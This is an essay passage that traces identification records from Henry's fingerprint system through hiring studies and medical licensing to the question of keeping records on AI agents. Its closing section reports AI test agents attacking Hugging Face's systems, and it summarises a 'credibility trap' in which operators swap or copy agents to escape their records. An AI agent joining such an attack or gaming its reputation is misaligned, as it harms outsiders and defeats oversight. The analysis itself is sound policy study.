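Edward Henry ran the police in Bengal before he took charge of London's Metropolitan Police. Before him, William Herschel, a magistrate in Bengal's Hooghly district, had made people print their fingers on the deeds they registered, to prevent impersonation, but the practice lapsed after he left. Galton had shown that the ridges keep their details from birth until after death. Comparing prints could therefore show whether they came from the same person, but nobody had a good way to search thousands of prints for an unknown person's. So a British committee of 1894 preferred Bertillon's system for the main filing and used fingerprints only to subdivide it.

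Henry's office solved the problem with arithmetic, much of which historians credit to two of his Indian officers, Azizul Haque and Hem Chandra Bose. A clerk classifies the pattern on each finger as a whorl, meaning roughly that the ridges form circles or spirals, and counts anything else as a loop. Two options for each of ten fingers give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. To find the right pigeon-hole, the clerk takes the fingers in five pairs and gives each whorl the value of its pair.

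| Pair of fingers | Value of a whorl | First finger | Second finger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right thumb, right index | 16 | loop: 0 | whorl: 16 |
| Right middle, right ring | 8 | whorl: 8 | loop: 0 |
| Right little, left thumb | 4 | loop: 0 | loop: 0 |
| Left index, left middle | 2 | whorl: 2 | whorl: 2 |
| Left ring, left little | 1 | loop: 0 | whorl: 1 |
| Total, plus one | | 11 | 20 |

Fingerprint cards were filed in a cabinet with 32 rows of 32 pigeon-holes, where one person's prints might belong in the twentieth pigeon-hole of the eleventh row. In 1899, clerks opened 707 pigeon-holes for 500 fingerprint searches, about 1.4 each, in a collection roughly the same size as the one filed by measurements. In a file of 30,000 people spread evenly, a clerk would examine about 1,140 cards per search using measurements and about 41 using fingerprints.

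Fingerprints did not spread evenly across the pigeon-holes either. About 65 per cent of prints are not whorls, so if a person's fingers were independent of one another, the pigeon-hole for people with no whorls would hold about 400 of those 30,000 people, instead of the 29 expected from an even spread. The fingers of one hand tend to resemble each other, which makes this group larger still. Clerks divided it into a dozen files by features such as arches on the index fingers.

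Henry had an interest in the outcome, since the fingerprint classification was his, but his practical arguments are persuasive. Measuring needed costly instruments and trained staff, while anyone could take fingerprints with a piece of tin and some printer's ink after half an hour's practice. Taking prints was more than four times as fast, and nobody had to undress. A young offender's measurements also changed as he grew. Most important, if an officer misread his callipers, the wrong number stayed on the card and no clerk at headquarters could discover it. A fingerprint came straight from the skin, so a clerk who misfiled one could look at it again and correct the mistake. Printing the fingers in the wrong order did little harm, because officers also pressed the four fingers of each hand down together and clerks compared the two sets.

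A committee of two senior officials recommended the change from body measurements to fingerprints to the government of India in 1897, and England followed in 1901. English police made 10,468 identifications in 1911, more than twenty times as many as in the best year of measurement. The better method explains part of the difference, but police had also widened the list of offences for which they took prints, and Henry admits that the totals depend on whom the system covers. Natal, where officials fingerprinted Africans for nearly all minor offences, recorded 18,425 recognitions in 1907, more than twice the English figure for that year.

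Governments soon took fingerprints from people who were under no suspicion. In India, pensioners gave prints so that relatives could not keep collecting their pensions after they died, and the Transvaal held about 50,000 sets from Chinese labourers, mainly to catch deserters. The Survey of India, the government's mapmaking department, sent a copy of a dismissed worker's thumbprint to all its field parties so that he could not get hired again under another name. This blocked re-entry, in the sense used for villages and merchants, even though the people turning him away did not know him.

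Juries took longer to convince than officials. In Birmingham in 1908, a burglar left fingerprints on a champagne bottle, and the prosecution pointed out twelve matching ridge details. The judge twice invited the jury to say it was not satisfied, but it convicted the burglar.

The United States had many separate police collections until 1924, when the Bureau of Investigation, later the FBI, combined two large ones with more than 800,000 cards in total. Since 1999 computers have searched the national file by comparing the positions of ridge endings and forks in fingerprints, which cut the time for a check from weeks to hours. Police use a linked index to find which states hold records on a person. Identification then stopped being the main weakness of police files, and how other people used the files became more important.

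### What employers do with a record

Medieval neighbours who shunned a thief knew him, but an employer who reads a conviction on a form usually knows nothing else about the applicant. The sociologist Devah Pager tested how employers respond to a conviction. In 2001 she sent a white pair and a black pair of 23-year-old male students to apply for entry-level jobs in Milwaukee. The two men in each pair applied to the same employers, one day apart, with equivalent qualifications, but one claimed a felony drug conviction and 18 months in prison. They swapped roles every week so that neither man's personality could explain any difference in their results. The white pair visited 150 employers and the black pair visited 200.

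| Applicant | Employers who called back | Applications per callback |
|---|---|---|
| White, no record | 34% | 3 |
| White, record | 17% | 6 |
| Black, no record | 14% | 7 |
| Black, record | 5% | 20 |

A criminal record halved a white applicant's chances of a callback and cut a black applicant's by 64 per cent. Pager could not establish that a record hurt black applicants more, because the difference between those two effects was not statistically significant, and black applicants with a record received only ten callbacks from 200 applications. The effect of race was measured by comparing two different pairs of men, so it could partly reflect differences between them, but it also appeared in New York, where Pager (2009) and her co-authors found that black and Latino applicants with clean backgrounds did no better than white applicants just released from prison.

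Employers showed little interest in the circumstances of a conviction. Wisconsin law let them consider one only if it was closely related to the job, yet about three quarters of the application forms asked about convictions. Testers supplied references, including a parole officer, but only four of the 350 employers checked any. One white tester spent nearly 45 minutes on an application to a trucking firm, including a maths test. After the supervisor looked at it, the secretary told him the job was already filled. There were exceptions, such as one owner who said he liked hiring people fresh out of prison because they worked hard to avoid going back.

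### When employers cannot see the record

Campaigners responded with "ban the box" laws, named after the tick-box for convictions on application forms. These laws forbid employers to ask about convictions at the start but allow a check later, after the first interview in New Jersey and after a conditional job offer in New York City. Supporters hoped that an employer who had met someone would find it harder to reject him, and that black men, who more often have records, would benefit most.

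Removing the conviction question from job applications could lead employers to turn away black applicants who have no record. Agan and Starr, an economist and a law professor, cite an estimate that 25 per cent of black Americans have a felony conviction, compared with 6 per cent of everybody else. Suppose those rates hold among 100 black and 100 white applicants, and an employer spends $100 on each interview and gains $120 if he can hire the applicant, but nothing if the applicant has a record. If the form asks about convictions, he interviews the 75 black and 94 white applicants who have none. If it doesn't, an interview with a black applicant is worth 0.75 × 120 − 100 = −$10 on average, and one with a white applicant is worth 0.94 × 120 − 100 = $12.80. He therefore interviews all the white applicants, including six with records, and turns away all the black applicants, 75 of whom have no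 record. Economists call this statistical discrimination, and American law forbids it even when the averages are accurate.

To find out whether employers behave like this, Agan and Starr (2016), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination*, sent nearly 15,000 invented online applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after bans on asking about convictions took effect there in 2015. They sent the applications in pairs, one from an apparently black man and one from an apparently white man, and randomly gave some applicants a felony conviction. Many companies had never asked about convictions, so the bans did not affect them. Agan and Starr measured how much the gap between white and black callbacks changed at companies that removed the question, and subtracted the change over the same months at companies that had never asked it. This removes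 the effect of anything that influenced both kinds of company equally, such as a change in the local economy.

Agan and Starr (2018) found, in the published version of *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, that employers who asked about criminal records on job applications were 63 per cent more likely to call applicants without a conviction. Before bans on the question, white applicants to companies that asked it got 7 per cent more callbacks than similar black applicants. Afterwards, they got 43 per cent more. The gap widened partly because black applicants without convictions lost callbacks and partly because white applicants with convictions gained them. A year out of work, which employers could have taken as a sign of prison, had no significant effect on callbacks. Agan and Starr's preferred explanation is that employers used race to guess who had a conviction and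 exaggerated the real difference in conviction rates between black and white applicants.

Merchants in medieval towns also judged strangers by their group, but the town could make a debtor pay. A job applicant has no such power over strangers of the same race. If employers treat him as a likely convict whatever he has done, a clean record benefits him less, which weakens the deterrent that records are supposed to provide.

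Economists disagree about how these laws affect employment. According to the Washington Examiner's *Study*, an opinion piece, Daniel Shoag and Stan Veuger concluded that they help low-skilled African American workers and probably harm women, while Jennifer Doleac found that black and Hispanic men without college degrees were less likely to have jobs after a ban. The Collateral Consequences Resource Center's *Do ban-the-box policies increase racial discrimination in hiring?* reports that the National Employment Law Project, an advocacy group, has published a critique of the studies unfavorable to the bans. Some of the disagreement may come from measuring different things. Agan and Starr counted callbacks rather than hires, and they studied private employers, whereas most bans apply only to public ones. Their evidence on how employers treat applications is stronger than the evidence on employment,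 because they controlled every detail that the employer saw.

### Missing outcomes and wrong matches

Real criminal records are less reliable than the invented convictions that Pager's testers consistently reported. This is partly because two different offices create each record. Police send in fingerprints and a charge on the day of an arrest. Months later, a prosecutor or court clerk has to report how the case ended and attach the report to the right arrest, usually with a tracking number. If a clerk leaves out the number, or a prosecutor drops the case and tells nobody, the file shows an arrest with no outcome. In 2006 the US Department of Justice estimated that about half the arrest records in the FBI's national index had no final outcome. Congress's audit office reported in 2015 that 20 states had outcomes for more than three quarters of their arrest records, up from 16 six years earlier.

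An employer who sees such an entry may hold it against someone who was never convicted. *The Edge of Stigma*, an experiment much like Pager's, sent matched pairs of young men to apply for 300 entry-level jobs. One man in each pair reported an arrest for disorderly conduct that had not led to a conviction, which lowered the callback rate for these men by about 4 percentage points. A felony conviction lowered the rate for Pager's white testers by 17 points, so employers penalized the arrest less than a felony conviction.

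Private employers usually cannot search police fingerprint files. They buy reports from commercial firms, which collect court records and match them to applicants mostly by name and date of birth, a method the police began to abandon in the 1880s. Matching this way risks confusing people, as it does in credit files. In a 2024 study, the sociologists Sarah Lageson and Robert Stewart compared official state records with commercial reports on the same 101 people. In the reports covered by federal accuracy rules, 60 per cent of these people had at least one entry that the official record did not support, and 90 per cent had at least one genuine entry missing. The sample is small, but errors on that scale are hard to dismiss.

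Fingerprints from a crime scene can also mislead, because a smudge from one finger contains much less information than ten clean prints taken at a police station. In 2004 the FBI matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, who spent two weeks in custody before Spanish police identified another man. In a 2011 test of 169 examiners, about one in a thousand comparisons of prints from different people ended in a false match. That rate is low, but a larger file is more likely to contain a stranger whose print closely resembles the one from the scene.

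Even an accurate criminal record affects someone only after they have done harm and been convicted. Governments decided that this was too late in medicine, law and a growing number of trades, and barred people from practising until a board had checked them.

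## Professional licensing

In 1850, a wholesaler knew whether a shopkeeper had paid him, but a patient who got better after seeing a doctor did not know whether the doctor had helped, because most illnesses end without treatment. If the patient died, his widow could not tell whether a better doctor would have saved him. Economists call such services credence goods because buyers have to take their quality on trust even after receiving them.

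Neighbours' experiences are a limited guide to a doctor's skill. Suppose 90 per cent of a good doctor's patients recover and 80 per cent of a bad doctor's. If someone asks ten patients of each, the bad doctor will look at least as good about 38 per cent of the time. A fairly reliable comparison needs about 200 patients of each, all with similar complaints.

A professional licence is the state's permission to practise, granted to people who meet certain requirements, and practising without one is an offence. In medicine, examiners who know the subject test candidates before they treat anyone, instead of leaving patients to judge them afterwards. A patient then needs to know only whether a doctor has a licence. Kandori listed licences among the labels that could keep strangers honest, but his labels changed after every act, while a doctor may keep the same licence for forty years.

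### From guilds to state boards

In medieval guilds, the associations that controlled a town's trades, masters trained apprentices for years, judged their work before admitting them, and inspected one another's workshops. They also had a say in how many competitors they faced. The Regulatory Transparency Project's *Occupational Licensing Run Wild*, which is critical of licensing, finds elementary forms of medical licensing in Germany, Naples, Sicily and Spain in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries.

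In early America, several states let societies of doctors examine and license new ones. These laws had little effect, and Law and Kim (2004) note in *Specialization and Regulation* that colonial laws generally did not stop unlicensed people from practising. Most states repealed their medical licensing laws in the 1830s and 1840s, when herbalists and homeopaths had large followings and many voters saw the doctors' privileges as a monopoly. Law and Kim argue that patients in small towns could rely on a doctor's local reputation, which became harder as people moved to cities.

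A West Virginia case settled whether a state could require a licence. In April 1867 the physician James Reeves organised the meeting that founded the state's medical society. According to the Neal Museum's *James Reeves and the Professionalization of Medicine* (2024), only 22 of the 390 physicians in the census attended, and Reeves told them he wanted an organisation that put science above charlatans. In 1882 the legislature required every doctor to obtain a certificate from the state board of health. To get one, a doctor had to show a diploma from a reputable medical college, prove that he had practised in the state continuously for the ten years before March 1881, or pass the board's examination. The ten-year rule let established doctors keep working based on their local standing.

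Frank Dent had practised for about five years and held a diploma from a Cincinnati college that taught botanical remedies. The board, whose secretary was Reeves, did not consider the college reputable. A grand jury in Preston County indicted Dent in November 1882, and the West Virginia Supreme Court upheld the law two years later in *State of West Virginia v. Dent*. He appealed, arguing that the state had taken away his livelihood without due process. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him in *Dent v. State of West Virginia* on 14 January 1889. Justice Stephen Field reasoned that anyone may need a doctor but few people can judge one, so patients have to rely on the licence. A summary of the decision on Justia, a legal database, says the state may demand a degree of skill on which the community "may confidently rely".

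The University of Oregon's *Tell Me Mohr*, about the historian James Mohr's book on the case, calls the West Virginia statute the first effective medical licence law. Illinois has a rival claim. It passed a licensing law in 1877, and a year later its board of health estimated that at least 1,400 people without medical degrees had been forced out of the state. Law and Kim count 42 states with some law regulating doctors by 1890, so the Supreme Court mostly protected laws that legislatures had already passed.

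Many of these laws accepted a diploma as proof of competence, which made a diploma valuable even if the college taught very little. Some colleges were businesses that depended on fees, admitted students without a secondary education, and gave them no contact with patients. Abraham Flexner, a former headmaster with no medical training, visited all 155 medical schools in the United States and Canada for the Carnegie Foundation and published his findings in 1910. He described each school's laboratories and entrance requirements, often scathingly, and recommended keeping 31 of the schools. The report was effective because state boards could refuse to license graduates of schools they considered inferior, and a school whose graduates could not practise soon ran out of students.

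The number of American medical schools had already fallen from 162 in 1906 to 131 in 1910, the year of the Flexner report, which people often credit with closing the bad schools. The American Medical Association, the main doctors' organisation, had by then been inspecting and grading schools for several years. The number fell to 95 by 1915. Higher standards harmed black students in particular, because five of the seven medical schools for them closed at a time when most of the others would not admit them.

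### Why a market might need a licence

In professional services the seller knows more about quality than the buyer does, whereas credit bureaus dealt with customers who knew more about their own reliability than lenders did. Akerlof (1970) showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* that when sellers know more than buyers, poor goods can drive out better ones, using second-hand cars as his main example. He listed licensing among the institutions that counteract the problem.

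Suppose a town has five doctors. A visit to the best is worth $120 to a patient, and visits to the others are worth $96, $72, $48 and $24. In the time a visit takes, each doctor could earn five sixths of its value in other work, so the best gives up $100 a visit by practising and the worst gives up $20. If patients could tell the doctors apart, all five would practise at prices that suited both them and their patients.

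Patients who cannot tell which of five doctors are better will pay only the $72 that an average visit is worth, so the two best doctors leave for other work. An average visit to the remaining three is worth $48, so the third-best doctor leaves, and then the fourth. Only the worst is still practising, at $24 a visit.

The economist Hayne Leland asked in 1979 whether a minimum standard would help. In the table, a board admits only doctors above a certain quality, and patients pay the average value of the doctors who stay. The last column shows what a visit to each remaining doctor is worth, minus what those doctors could earn elsewhere.

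| Doctors the board admits | Doctors who stay | Price of a visit | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| all five | the worst | $24 | $4 |
| the best four | third and fourth | $60 | $20 |
| the best three | second and third | $84 | $28 |
| the best two | first and second | $108 | $36 |
| only the best | first | $120 | $20 |

Every standard in the table is better than none, but the strictest does worse than the next strictest because it excludes a doctor worth seeing. Leland concluded that minimum standards raise welfare in some markets but are not generally the best possible solution. Healthcare Economist, a blog that summarises his model, adds that certification would probably be better. Under certification, a board identifies who has passed and lets everyone else practise without its approval. If it certified the two best doctors in the example, they would stay at $108 and the worst would still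 see patients at $24, for a total gain of $40.

The example assumes that the best doctors also have the best alternatives. In a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, Metzger studied a market in which suppliers' opportunity costs instead fall as quality rises. He agreed that Akerlof's problem is general, but rejected Leland's conclusions that such markets will generally supply too little quality and that licensing will always be desirable. The danger of bad doctors driving out good ones therefore does not by itself justify licensing.

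Leland also found that a profession is likely to set too high a standard if it sets its own. For example, a larger town might have 100 doctors, all competent, who could each earn $40 a visit elsewhere. The more doctors there are, the lower the price has to be to fill their appointments, and with 100 of them it is $40. If their own board fails half of them and the price rises by $1 for each doctor removed, the remaining 50 charge $90. They gain $2,500 in total for each round of visits, while patients lose $3,750.

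In 1945, Milton Friedman and Simon Kuznets accused American doctors of using licensing to limit competition, and economists have tended to believe the charge ever since. Law and Kim open their paper with an old story about a trade association that asked a governor to license its members. The governor asked whether they wanted to protect the public or create a monopoly, and their spokesman said they were interested in "a little of each".

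### What licences did to doctors and midwives

The two explanations are hard to separate because both predict that practitioners will support licensing and that it will reduce their number and raise their pay. Only the protective explanation predicts that the work will improve, so Law and Kim looked at when American states adopted licences and what happened to patients.

One study compared eleven occupations, from doctors to plumbers, between 1880 and 1930, and estimated the chance that a state without a licensing law would adopt one. Its pooled estimates imply that the odds were about 1.6 times as high in a state where half the people lived in towns as in one where a fifth did. This is what we would expect if licences were a substitute where people no longer knew practitioners by reputation. But the estimates also imply that the odds almost tripled when an occupation grew from one worker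 per thousand people to two, which fits the view that practitioners lobbied for protection. When each occupation was analysed separately, the effect of town life was statistically clear only for architects, lawyers, doctors and vets.

Licensing slowed the growth of four occupations: doctors, dentists, vets and architects. Law and Kim point out that people hire the first three directly and can suffer badly from poor work. By contrast, a factory can judge its own engineers, and a bad haircut does little harm. Law and Kim acknowledge that architects don't fit this pattern.

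The licensing rules that most reduced the number of doctors were the requirements for a four-year medical degree and for two years of college beforehand. Law and Kim found that stricter rules had no significant effect on doctors' incomes in 1929–32, even though they used the same survey as Friedman and Kuznets. This is limited evidence, because by then states differed in only three requirements. States with stricter rules had fewer infant deaths, maternal deaths and deaths from appendicitis, but deaths from cancer, which doctors could not then prevent, did not change significantly.

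Licensing also seems to have made doctors easier to sue. The number of malpractice cases in state appeal courts rose after states introduced a licensing examination or required a four-year degree. Law and Kim suggest that courts judged a doctor by the standard of care in his area, and that this standard was hard to define while anyone could call himself a doctor.

Midwives provide better evidence on quality. In *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020) object that Law and Kim's result for mothers came from only two years, 1920 and 1930, so some other difference between the states might explain it. They collected yearly figures on maternal deaths from 1900 to 1940, adding each state when its figures became available. In that period 22 states began to require licences for midwives, and 18 of them had figures from both before and after the change. Most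 births early in the century took place at home with a single attendant, so a death was much more closely connected to one person's work than in a modern hospital.

Licensing midwives reduced maternal deaths by 7 to 8 per cent. On average about 648 mothers died per 100,000 births, so this means 40 to 50 fewer deaths per 100,000. If midwives attended 40 per cent of births, and licensing affected only those, deaths among their patients fell by about 18 per cent. A neighbour could not have seen this difference, because a midwife who attended 30 births a year would lose a mother about once in five years at the average death rate, and about once in six if her risk fell by 18 per cent.

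Anderson and colleagues tried to rule out other explanations. Deaths were not already falling faster in states that were about to adopt licences. If doctors and hospitals had become cleaner at the same time, deaths from tetanus and from blood poisoning unrelated to childbirth should also have fallen, but they did not. Unrecorded local health campaigns could still have contributed.

Some states required little for a licence. Mississippi required no examination or schooling. It judged a midwife on her character, cleanliness, intelligence and "reputation for calling a doctor" when a birth went wrong, so officials there were partly recording what her neighbours already knew. In eight of the 18 states, basic instruction from a public health nurse or a county health officer was enough. Even these lighter requirements reduced deaths by about 5 per cent. The reduction looks larger where midwives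 had to graduate from a recognised school, but the difference is not statistically reliable. Much of the benefit may have come from teaching midwives to wash their hands, avoid unnecessary intervention and send for help.

Doctors had campaigned for these laws, and some wanted to abolish midwives altogether. They blamed midwives for the infections that killed many mothers, although studies at the time found higher death rates among women attended by doctors than among those attended by trained midwives. The campaign was self-interested, yet it produced a law that saved lives, so knowing who lobbied for a licence does not settle whether patients gained from it.

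Kiser (2024) studied births between 1989 and 2021 in states that began to license midwives who are not nurses. Home births rose by 20 to 30 per cent because more women could choose such a midwife, and she found little evidence that licensing affected the health of mothers or infants.

### The price of licensing today

About one in five employed American adults now holds a licence. Kleiner and Soltas (2022), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, estimated the economic cost of licensing from differences between states. For example, Minnesota licenses dental assistants but Wisconsin does not, and Texas licenses opticians but Louisiana does not. They measured the share of workers with a licence for each occupation in each state, then compared pay and employment where that share was unusually high or low for both the occupation and the state.

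Moving an occupation from no licences to universal licensing raised wages by 15 per cent and hours per worker by 3 per cent, and cut employment by 29 per cent. Together, these changes imply that clients spend roughly a sixth less on the occupation in total. In Kleiner and Soltas's model, this drop in spending is a sign that clients are worse off, because they would have bought more of the service if they thought the better quality was worth the higher price. They estimate that the extra quality makes up for 80 per cent of the price increase.

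Licensing reduces the value that an occupation creates for workers and clients by about 12 per cent, and workers bear 70 per cent of the loss. Their higher wages cover only about 60 per cent of the cost of the required training, which is mostly time spent not working. People already working in an occupation when it becomes licensed are often exempt from the new requirements, which helps explain why they support licensing.

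These estimates cover occupations that some states license and others do not, so they give no direct evidence about doctors or lawyers, whom every state licenses. Kleiner and Soltas extrapolated the pattern to such occupations and estimated that licensing raised what clients were willing to pay by 50 per cent, enough to make licensing worthwhile. This agrees with the evidence on midwives. Their method measures quality by what clients will pay, so it leaves out harm to third parties, such as a passer-by under badly built scaffolding. It also misses any quality that clients cannot recognise, and doctors were originally licensed because patients could not judge the quality of their work.

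### Doctors who moved on

A state board can also reprimand someone it has licensed, restrict his work, or suspend or revoke his licence. Boards learn about doctors' conduct mostly from complaints and from reports by hospitals and courts, not by watching them at work. Law and Kim note that members of the occupation largely filled the early boards, so doctors were judging their colleagues.

Until 1990 the main weakness was that a doctor who lost his licence in one state could still practise in another. Each state issued its own licence, and a doctor could hold several. If Ohio revoked his licence, he could move to a state where he already had another, or apply for a new one and leave Ohio off the form, much as French offenders had once given false birthplaces. The Federation of State Medical Boards circulated lists of disciplined doctors, but it relied on each board to report its decisions.

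Congress passed the Health Care Quality Improvement Act in 1986, partly to stop incompetent doctors from moving between states "without disclosure or discovery". The act set up the National Practitioner Data Bank, which opened on 1 September 1990. Insurers must report every payment they make to settle a malpractice claim against a practitioner, and state licensing boards must report disciplinary action. Hospitals must report when they restrict a doctor's right to work there for more than 30 days because of his competence or conduct, and when a doctor resigns to avoid an investigation or during one. A hospital must check a doctor's file before taking him on and every two years afterwards. If it doesn't, a court can treat the hospital as having known what the file contained. The doctor gets a copy of each report and can dispute it or add a statement, much as a borrower can with a credit report.

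The Data Bank linked a doctor's record in one state to his application in another, but it had no records from before it opened. In 1985 an Illinois court had convicted a doctor named Michael Swango of poisoning his co-workers on an ambulance crew. In 1992 a hospital training programme in South Dakota accepted him after he lied about the conviction. It dismissed him when the truth came out, and a programme in New York accepted him the next year. He later pleaded guilty to murdering three patients there.

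Hospitals also have reasons not to report. Unlike a lender that belongs to a credit bureau, a hospital can read everyone else's reports even if it never files any. If it reports a surgeon, he may sue, and the benefit goes to patients at the next hospital where he works. The Act protects hospitals from damages when they discipline doctors in good faith, and the government can withdraw that protection for three years from a hospital that fails to report. The threat of losing it seems to have been a weak incentive. Public Citizen, a consumer group, found in 2009 that nearly half of American hospitals had never reported a doctor.

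Some harm goes unreported without anyone breaking the rules. A hospital does not have to report a surgeon if it restricts him for 30 days or less, or if he resigns before it begins an investigation. A malpractice claim can stay off a doctor's record if the patient drops him from the suit and settles with his employer alone. In 2012 a hospital near Dallas let the neurosurgeon Christopher Duntsch resign after one of his patients was left paralysed and another bled to death. According to a 2018 ProPublica article, the hospital did not report him to the Data Bank, and he went on to injure patients at other hospitals before the Texas board suspended his licence in 2013. A jury later convicted him over one of those operations, and he received a life sentence.

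The file can also make a careful doctor look worse than he is, because insurers sometimes settle weak claims to save the cost of a trial. Still, repeated payments are probably informative. In 2019 David Studdert and colleagues used the Data Bank's records to study about 480,000 doctors, and found that the 2 per cent with two or more paid claims accounted for 39 per cent of all claims. Doctors with many claims were no more likely than others to move to a new area, which is consistent with the Data Bank having stopped doctors from escaping their records by moving. Those with five or more claims had over twice the odds of moving into solo practice, where there may be no hospital to check the file or colleague to notice a mistake.

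Patients cannot check the National Practitioner Data Bank because Congress closed it to the public. Many state boards publish their own disciplinary decisions, but a patient has to know which states to search.

### What the examination leaves out

To get a licence, an American doctor must graduate from an approved medical school, work under supervision in a hospital for at least a year and pass a three-stage national examination. State boards also ask about criminal convictions. Most of this tests what candidates have learned, usually by their early thirties. To renew the licence, a doctor pays a fee and, in most states, takes a set number of hours of courses. Boards do not routinely re-examine doctors or check how their patients have done.

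Knowledge is only part of what makes a doctor safe. In 2005 Maxine Papadakis and colleagues compared 235 doctors whom state boards had disciplined with 469 others from the same three medical schools. The student files of 39 per cent of the disciplined doctors and 19 per cent of the others contained reports of unprofessional behaviour, such as persistent irresponsibility. Low marks were also more common among the disciplined doctors, but they predicted discipline much less well. A board that refused everyone with reports of unprofessional behaviour would also have turned away many good doctors.

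A report of bad conduct can lead to a useful sanction if someone submits it and a licensing board acts on it. Revoking a doctor's licence ends all his legal practice in that state, because he is one person and can work in only one place at a time. Licensing AI models in the same way would first require deciding what counts as one practitioner.

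## What a record could attach to when one AI model runs as millions of copies

When a state board revokes a doctor's licence, it knows which person it has stopped from practising. An AI system can work in thousands of places at once, and its operator can start, alter or delete copies within seconds, so anyone keeping a record of its conduct must first decide what the record is about.

### Model, instance, agent, developer and deployer

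A model is a trained AI system defined by its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. Running a model normally leaves its weights unchanged, so an operator can run many copies in parallel. Each running copy, with its own conversation or task, is an instance. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares instances to the running copies of a computer program, each of which gets its own number from the operating system. Instances of one model can serve different users and behave differently, so they may deserve different treatment.

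An agent is a model with instructions, tools and memory, set up to act towards a goal. A chatbot only answers its user, while an agent can also send emails, buy goods or run code. The developer trains the model, and the deployer uses it in a product or service.

Suppose a travel firm (the deployer) builds a booking assistant on a model it rents from an AI company (the developer). The agent is the model plus the firm's instructions and its connection to the airlines. If 40,000 customers use the assistant one morning, 40,000 instances are running. When one of them books the wrong flight, the cause may lie in the model's weights, the firm's instructions, the airline's website or the customer's request, and a complaint about "the assistant" does not identify which.

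### What each record would have captured at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents, running in a test, had probably carried it out (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, August 2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted about 1,200 agents in the test and about 700 that took part in the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). Each agent was a separate running copy, which makes it an instance in the sense used here.

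| Record attached to | What it would have captured | What a later reader could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | which 700 took part and which 500 did not | almost nothing, because nobody would meet the same instance again |
| Agent | the combination of model, instructions and tools in use | avoid that combination until somebody changed it |
| Model version | that instances of this version had joined an attack | take care with every product built on it |
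| Company | that OpenAI's test had harmed an outsider | sue, demand safeguards or deal with another company |

Separate records for each instance would have been the most precise and the least useful. They would not have shown that the 500 that didn't join were safer than those that did. If all 1,200 ran the same model with similar instructions, the difference may have come down to timing or to what each had read. Someone about to start a new instance under the same conditions would learn more from the overall share that joined, 58 per cent, than from any single record.

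We can infer little from that share about other conditions. A warning about the model version would also go to the travel firm, whose assistant only books flights. Oak Run's residents knew why a neighbour had shot a steer. A record on a model would similarly have to include its instructions, tools and setting.

Of the four, only the company was sure to exist afterwards, with money and a legal address, and it was the one that faced legal action. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, report that California sued the OpenAI Foundation on 16 November 2026 over several alleged attacks, including this one. The state alleges that OpenAI tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about their safety.

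Attribution was comparatively easy because OpenAI had both trained the models and run the test. If the agents had belonged to an anonymous customer using someone else's model, Hugging Face might not have been able to identify anyone to sue.

### The case against reputation for agents

Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, argue that reputation cannot work for agents built on language models, the kind of AI model that produces text. They describe a loop in which others observe a party's conduct, judge it, and then reward or avoid that party, which changes how it behaves. The loop needs eight conditions:

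- The party persists over time.
- Its past conduct predicts its future conduct.
- The same parties deal with each other again.
- Both the party and the community remember what happened.
- Other people can observe the conduct.
- A bad reputation hurts the party.
- A new identity is expensive.
- Others learn from seeing a cheat punished.

People roughly meet all eight conditions because each person has one body that persists, can suffer and is hard to replace. Hu and colleagues find four features of language-model agents that undermine these conditions.

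An AI agent consists of weights, controlling software, stored memory, instructions, access to tools and the text it is currently processing. An operator can replace any of these while the agent keeps its name. The term "modular assemblage" describes this arrangement. An agent's apparent character can also change with a line of instructions or drift during a long conversation, which is called "persona fluidity". In one experiment, assigning a model a persona made its output up to six times as toxic.

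Detachable memory means that a model's weights do not change with use, and operators can wipe or edit whatever an agent stores elsewhere. An agent told that it has been punished may write a convincing apology, but it keeps no memory of the punishment once its operator clears the text. Trivial fungibility means that copies cost almost nothing, so an operator can delete an agent with a bad record and start an identical one.

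| Features in combination | Conditions they break | What becomes impossible |
|---|---|---|
| replaceable parts and cheap copies | persistence, expensive identity | knowing whom the record is about |
| fluid persona and replaceable parts | predictive past, repeated dealings, informative observation | predicting conduct |
| detachable memory and cheap copies | memory, sensitivity to punishment, learning from others' punishment | correcting conduct |

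These failures produce what Hu and colleagues call a credibility trap, in which a good rating attracts trust that the agent has not earned. An operator could build a rating with a good model and then switch to a cheaper one. Someone could copy a trusted agent, alter it and benefit from the resemblance. An agent could also complete thousands of small deals honestly in a few hours and then cheat in a large one. They conclude that reputation is "structurally inapplicable" to such agents, and that people should constrain and monitor them while they act.

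Nowak's condition for cooperation, *q* > *c*/*b*, can express the argument about replaceable parts. Here *q* is the chance of knowing a partner's reputation, *c* is the cost of cooperating and *b* is the benefit to the partner. Let *r* be the chance that the agent behind a name is still the one that earned the reputation. If a record is useless once the agent has been replaced, the condition becomes *qr* > *c*/*b*. With a cost of 1, a benefit of 4 and *q* at 0.9, *r* must exceed 0.28. If an operator makes a significant change in one month out of five on average, *r* falls below 0.28 by the time an entry is six months old.

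### Which features follow from copying

Copying alone leads only to trivial fungibility. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot stop others from running them. But a record depends more on a scarce identifier than on a scarce agent. A registry could issue one number to each responsible owner, however many instances that owner runs. Hu and colleagues concede that large deposits could make false identities uneconomical, but they object that economic regulation would then be replacing reputation. The Maghribis' agents also had money at stake, often as goods of their own held by other traders, and reputation and money worked together.

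An honest operator can deal with replaceable parts by fixing an agent's set-up and publishing a digital fingerprint of it, a short code that changes if any part changes. Hu and colleagues recommend tying an agent's identity to its set-up in this way, so that any change would trigger a new evaluation and reset its reputation. They accept that reputation worked in RepuNet, a simulated society of agents whose identities and set-ups stayed fixed and which nobody attacked. Their strongest claim therefore applies to agents whose operators can change them in secret.

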